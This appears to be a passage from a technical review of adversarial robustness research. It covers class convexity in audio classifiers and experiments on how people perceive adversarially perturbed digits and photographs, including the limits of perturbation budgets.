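None of these comparisons measures whether a class has several clusters. The closest attempt, *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022), uses recordings instead of images. It studies AudioSet, a collection of two million ten-second video clips with 527 types of sound, and measures two properties of each class in a network's feature space.

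The first property, convexity, is the share of points between examples of a class that the network also assigns to that class. The estimate uses 2,000 random points, each on a line between two examples. A class with several clusters will often have low convexity, because the line between two clusters can pass through other classes. For example, if a class has five equal clusters, four-fifths of the lines join different clusters. If half of each such line lies outside the class and the other lines stay inside it, the convexity is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

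The other property is the density of examples in the outer shell of the class:

$$\rho = \frac{n-n_\tau}{\log V(R)-\log V(R_\tau)}.$$

Here n is the number of examples in the class, R is the distance from the class centre to its farthest example, and V(R) is the volume of a ball with that radius. A chosen share τ of the examples, such as 80%, lies within the inner radius R_τ of the centre, and n_τ is the number of those examples.

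Under PGD attack, performance fell less for classes with high convexity, and denser classes also tended to be more robust. The classes for sirens, bells and crying children were more robust than those for traffic and machinery. Li and colleagues graph the relationship but give no correlation coefficient, so its strength is hard to compare with that of label sharpness.

The result fits the theory that scattered classes are easier to attack, but convexity depends on how the network classifies inputs as well as on the data. A decision boundary that passes close to the examples could therefore lower both convexity and robustness, even if the class had only one cluster. A class with two distant clusters could also have a convexity of 1 if the network assigned everything between them to that class.

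The density measure also depends on training set size. Its numerator is a fixed share of the number of examples, so a class with ten times as many clips has ten times the density even if its shape is identical. Dense classes might be more robust because they are compact, or because the network had more examples to learn from. Using the same number of clips from every class, for both training and measurement, would separate the two explanations.

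## Human judgements of perturbed images

When a perturbation changes a classifier's label, the new label is an error only if the picture still shows what it showed before. If someone redraws a 3 until everyone reads it as a 5, a classifier that answers "5" is right. Pixel distances and computed resemblance scores can't settle when that happens, so researchers ask people. For each image x, there is some smallest change that moves it into another class in people's eyes:

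$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people assign } x+\delta \text{ to a different class}\}.$$

When the perturbation budget exceeds ε*(x), a classifier is expected to keep a label that has become wrong. Sensible budgets therefore have an upper limit, which differs between datasets and between images.

### Changing the digit that people see

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for such changes on MNIST without using a classifier. For each digit, their program slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits, picked the closest match, and altered the original to look more like it. One version limited the number of changed pixels by dividing the difference between the two images into clusters and applying only some of them, which could turn an 8 into a 3. Another limited the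 L∞ size of the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

| Digits | Share with a new label |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% |
| Few pixels changed (26 on average in successful cases) | 55% |
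| L∞ budget of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ budget of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ budget of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ budget of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At 0.4, hand editing succeeded more than twice as often as the program, so a failed search doesn't show that a digit is safe. The 26% at 0.3 is therefore best read as a lower bound.

Under the separation theorem, a classifier can keep every MNIST label within a perturbation budget of 0.3, but the theorem covers only images that belong to the classes as defined. People also recognise digits that look unlike any in MNIST.

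A classifier that rounds pixels to black or white can pass the usual test and still disagree with people. Such rounding might explain the robustness of saturated images. At a budget of 0.4, the ink of a purely black-and-white digit can fade from 1 to 0.6, and new strokes can reach 0.4. Rounding would undo all of these changes, including those that make people see a different digit.

### Robust networks that miss the change

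Tramèr and colleagues next tested classifiers on the digits that people had relabelled. An undefended network gave the new human label to 33% of the digits altered at 0.3, while a network adversarially trained at that budget gave it to none. Only about 21 digits had changed label at 0.3, so these percentages are rough. But the pattern held when the researchers trained networks against L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network's labels matched the human ones. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more.

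Another network had a proven accuracy of at least 87% on test digits under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after the perturbation.

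These networks do well on ordinary test images because MNIST covers only a narrow part of reading digits, with images that are centred, upright and nearly binary. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8, and this cue survives perturbations of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts during training brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

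### Why one budget can't fit every image

A small perturbation can change what some photographs show. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using an L2 perturbation of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but both changes fall within the same L2 budget. This problem arises in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object requires only a small L2 perturbation.

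Their general argument is that a perfect distance measure would place every image with the same label as x closer to x than any image with a different label. Pixel norms don't do this for natural images, because there is usually some image x₁ with the same label as x that is farther from x than x₂, the nearest image with a different label. A classifier that resists perturbations only up to the distance of x₂ may get x₁ wrong, and one that resists larger perturbations gets x₂ wrong.

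Improving the distance measure is difficult. With a perfect measure, copying the label of the nearest known example would classify every image correctly, so finding one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

This argument shows that bounding a norm cannot give complete protection, but small budgets are still useful. If a budget is below ε*(x) for nearly every test image, then nearly every label change within that budget is a real error. The practical question for a dataset is how often the usual budget exceeds ε*(x).

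### Attacked photographs that people misread

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested their best network on CIFAR-10 at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. It had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that the network had misclassified.

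The three people got about 64% of these images right on average. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The researchers had separately fitted curves for how robust accuracy grows with network size, data and computing power, and these also levelled off near 90%.

The agreement between the two figures may be partly luck. The attack targeted one network, and attacks on a different network would produce different images. The attack also wasn't designed to fool people, so the 90% figure doesn't measure human robustness. Some of the images were hard to recognise even before the attack. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. If that means percentage points, they got about 89% of the clean versions right, and roughly 3 of the 9.5 points missing from the human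 score come from images that people misread even without an attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used a looser test to decide which images still fitted their labels. An image passed if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In total, 727 images failed, or 7.3% of the full test set. In 39% of the failures, most raters made the same mistake as the network, and the other failed images showed no clear object. Excluding all the failures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

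In April 2026, the 73.71% from 2024 was still the best result on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. A later entry reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but stronger attacks reduced it to 73.10%. The best network is about 17 points below the estimated human score, so invalid images explain less than half of its errors.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a similar effect for perturbations of size 8/255. Choosing from a short list of classes, most of a lecture audience labelled an attacked picture of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain, as the classifier had. Because the two images were selected, they don't show how common the effect is.

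Larger budgets are harder to justify on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, yet some defences are designed to withstand 32/255.

### Pictures that people can't tell apart

A much stricter definition of an adversarial example avoids the problem of changed labels by requiring that people see no difference between the two inputs. Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, calls two inputs Doppelgängers if a person can't tell them apart, and calls such a pair adversarial Doppelgängers if a classifier gives them different labels.

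The usual budgets don't guarantee that a change is invisible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people were poor at detecting small perturbations but readily noticed those of 8 brightness steps (8/255). In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people looking for perturbations flagged only 27.4% of attacked images at a budget of 8 steps and 42% at 16. Visibility also depends on the attack. When people had to pick the 20 most perturbed-looking images out of 40, all attacked with a budget of 16 steps, they picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from another.

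Kamberov proves that for some classification tasks, every classifier has adversarial Doppelgängers, which are inputs that people can't tell apart but the classifier labels differently. This happens because invisible differences can add up to a visible one. Suppose people can't distinguish two brightness levels less than 2% apart. Then 36 equal percentage steps, each too small to see, can double the brightness. A classifier that labels the starting level "dark" and the final level "bright" must switch labels at some step, and the levels just before and after that step are adversarial Doppelgängers.

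Inputs linked by a chain of Doppelgängers form a group. A classifier avoids adversarial Doppelgängers only if it gives every input in a group the same label, so it can't use more labels than there are groups. If a task requires more, Kamberov calls it not well defined, and no training method can make a classifier for it robust to adversarial Doppelgängers.

Whether a classifier can be robust to changes people can't see depends on which images count as inputs. A photograph of a cat can be faded into one of a dog in 255 steps, with no pixel value changing by more than one brightness level per step. If people can't see the change in a single step and every intermediate image counts as an input, even telling cats from dogs is not well defined. Adding an "unclear" label wouldn't help, because the classifier would still have to switch from "cat" to "unclear" at some step. But if only real photographs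 count, the sequence may have gaps, and a robust classifier may exist.

The theorem shows only that some vulnerable pair exists. Most cat images could be far from the point where the label switches, so the result gives little information about typical perturbation sizes. It is purely theoretical, with no new experiment on what people can distinguish.

Kamberov also shows that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on well-defined tasks. Suppose the Doppelgängers of each image make up at least a thousandth of its class. A classifier that mislabels less than a thousandth of every class can't mislabel all the Doppelgängers of any image. Every image it gets wrong therefore has a Doppelgänger that it gets right, so removing its adversarial Doppelgängers would also remove its ordinary errors.

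### Perturbations that shift human choices

Adversarial perturbations can also influence people without changing what the picture plainly shows. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people with ImageNet photographs. They made the perturbations using ten networks at once, after blurring each network's input to imitate the human eye. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 32 brightness steps out of 255 (the L∞ limit), which was large enough to see but too small to change how someone with time to look would classify the image.

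Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a sequence of high-contrast patterns. People then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. They made more mistakes on the attacked photographs than on photographs with the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation has almost the same statistics, so the extra errors weren't simply due to noise. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase in errors.

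In another condition, with a perturbation budget of 40 steps, neither label was correct. People might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the target label more than half the time for all three pairs of labels, so the perturbations affected which wrong answer they gave as well as how often they were wrong.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named class, such as a cat. In the best-controlled experiment, the two versions were perturbed towards different wrong classes. People's choices changed with the class they were asked about, so they weren't just picking the more distorted image.

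The effect was small but consistent. With perturbations of two brightness steps, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that hadn't been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the perturbation budget, but they still made few errors when classifying a single image perturbed by 16 steps.

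The perturbations in Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, had a far larger effect. The study used 224 by 224 pixel photographs from the nine animal classes of Restricted ImageNet and an L2 budget of up to 30, which is an RMS change of up to about 20 brightness steps. The L2 distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130, so the perturbation covers at most 23% of the distance to a typical other image. The 119 raters saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among all nine classes.

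At the full budget, untargeted attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 changed about 90% of human answers. Targeted attacks led people to choose the target class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and blending in part of a real photograph of the target class both had almost no effect on people at the same budget.

The size of a perturbation is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes what people see. A budget of 16 steps on the 256-pixel images of Veerabadran and colleagues allows an L2 norm of up to 27.8, close to the 30 that Gaziv and colleagues used, yet the effects on people were very different. The tasks also differed, but the direct comparison between the two kinds of ResNet-50 suggests that adversarial training matters most. This fits the evidence that attacks on adversarially trained networks add visible features of the target.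 Invalid images are thus likely to be more common in tests of robust networks than of ordinary ones.

### Viewing time, answer options and resolution

Brief viewing probably exaggerates some of these effects, but it doesn't explain all of them. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs at a budget of 32 steps, people made errors on 13.5% of trials with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. They note that the perturbation may have hidden important parts of the animal. Gaziv and colleagues found similar disruption at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, but they didn't test unlimited viewing.

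Forced choice is a more serious limitation, because people have to answer even if they see neither option. A 52% preference for the "more cat-like" version of an omelette doesn't mean that anyone saw a cat. Gaziv and colleagues gave people nine options, which makes lucky guesses rarer, but people still couldn't answer that the picture showed nothing recognisable.

Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could reliably anticipate the labels that networks give to adversarial images, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled the choice of images and answer options. Many of these images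 were synthetic, so the criticism doesn't directly apply to slightly perturbed photographs. The flipped perturbations and paired questions in the later experiments also rule out some simple guessing strategies.

Low resolution affects the CIFAR-10 study most, because a small change to such a small image can remove much of the evidence for its class. All three raters also belonged to the research team. Bartoldson and colleagues call their study small and have put some of the images in an online quiz so that others can check the estimates.

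The studies don't yet give a human limit that is comparable across datasets:

| Dataset | Budget | Largest RMS change, in brightness steps | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, edited by hand | L∞ 0.3 | 77 | New label for 26% of digits |
| MNIST, edited by hand | L∞ 0.4 | 102 | New label for 88% of digits |
| CIFAR-10, attack on a robust network | L∞ 8/255 | 8 | 7.3% of images no longer fit their label |
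| Restricted ImageNet, attack on a robust network | L2 30 | 20 | About 90% of answers changed after 200 ms |

The table suggests that digits tolerate larger changes than photographs before people relabel them, which is consistent with the customary budgets. But a person edited the digits to try to change their labels, while attacks on networks produced the changes to the photographs. Each method may miss smaller changes that would make people relabel an image, so the true limits could be lower on all three datasets. A fair comparison would use the same search method, unlimited viewing time and a "none of these" option on every dataset, and record the smallest change at which most people switch labels.
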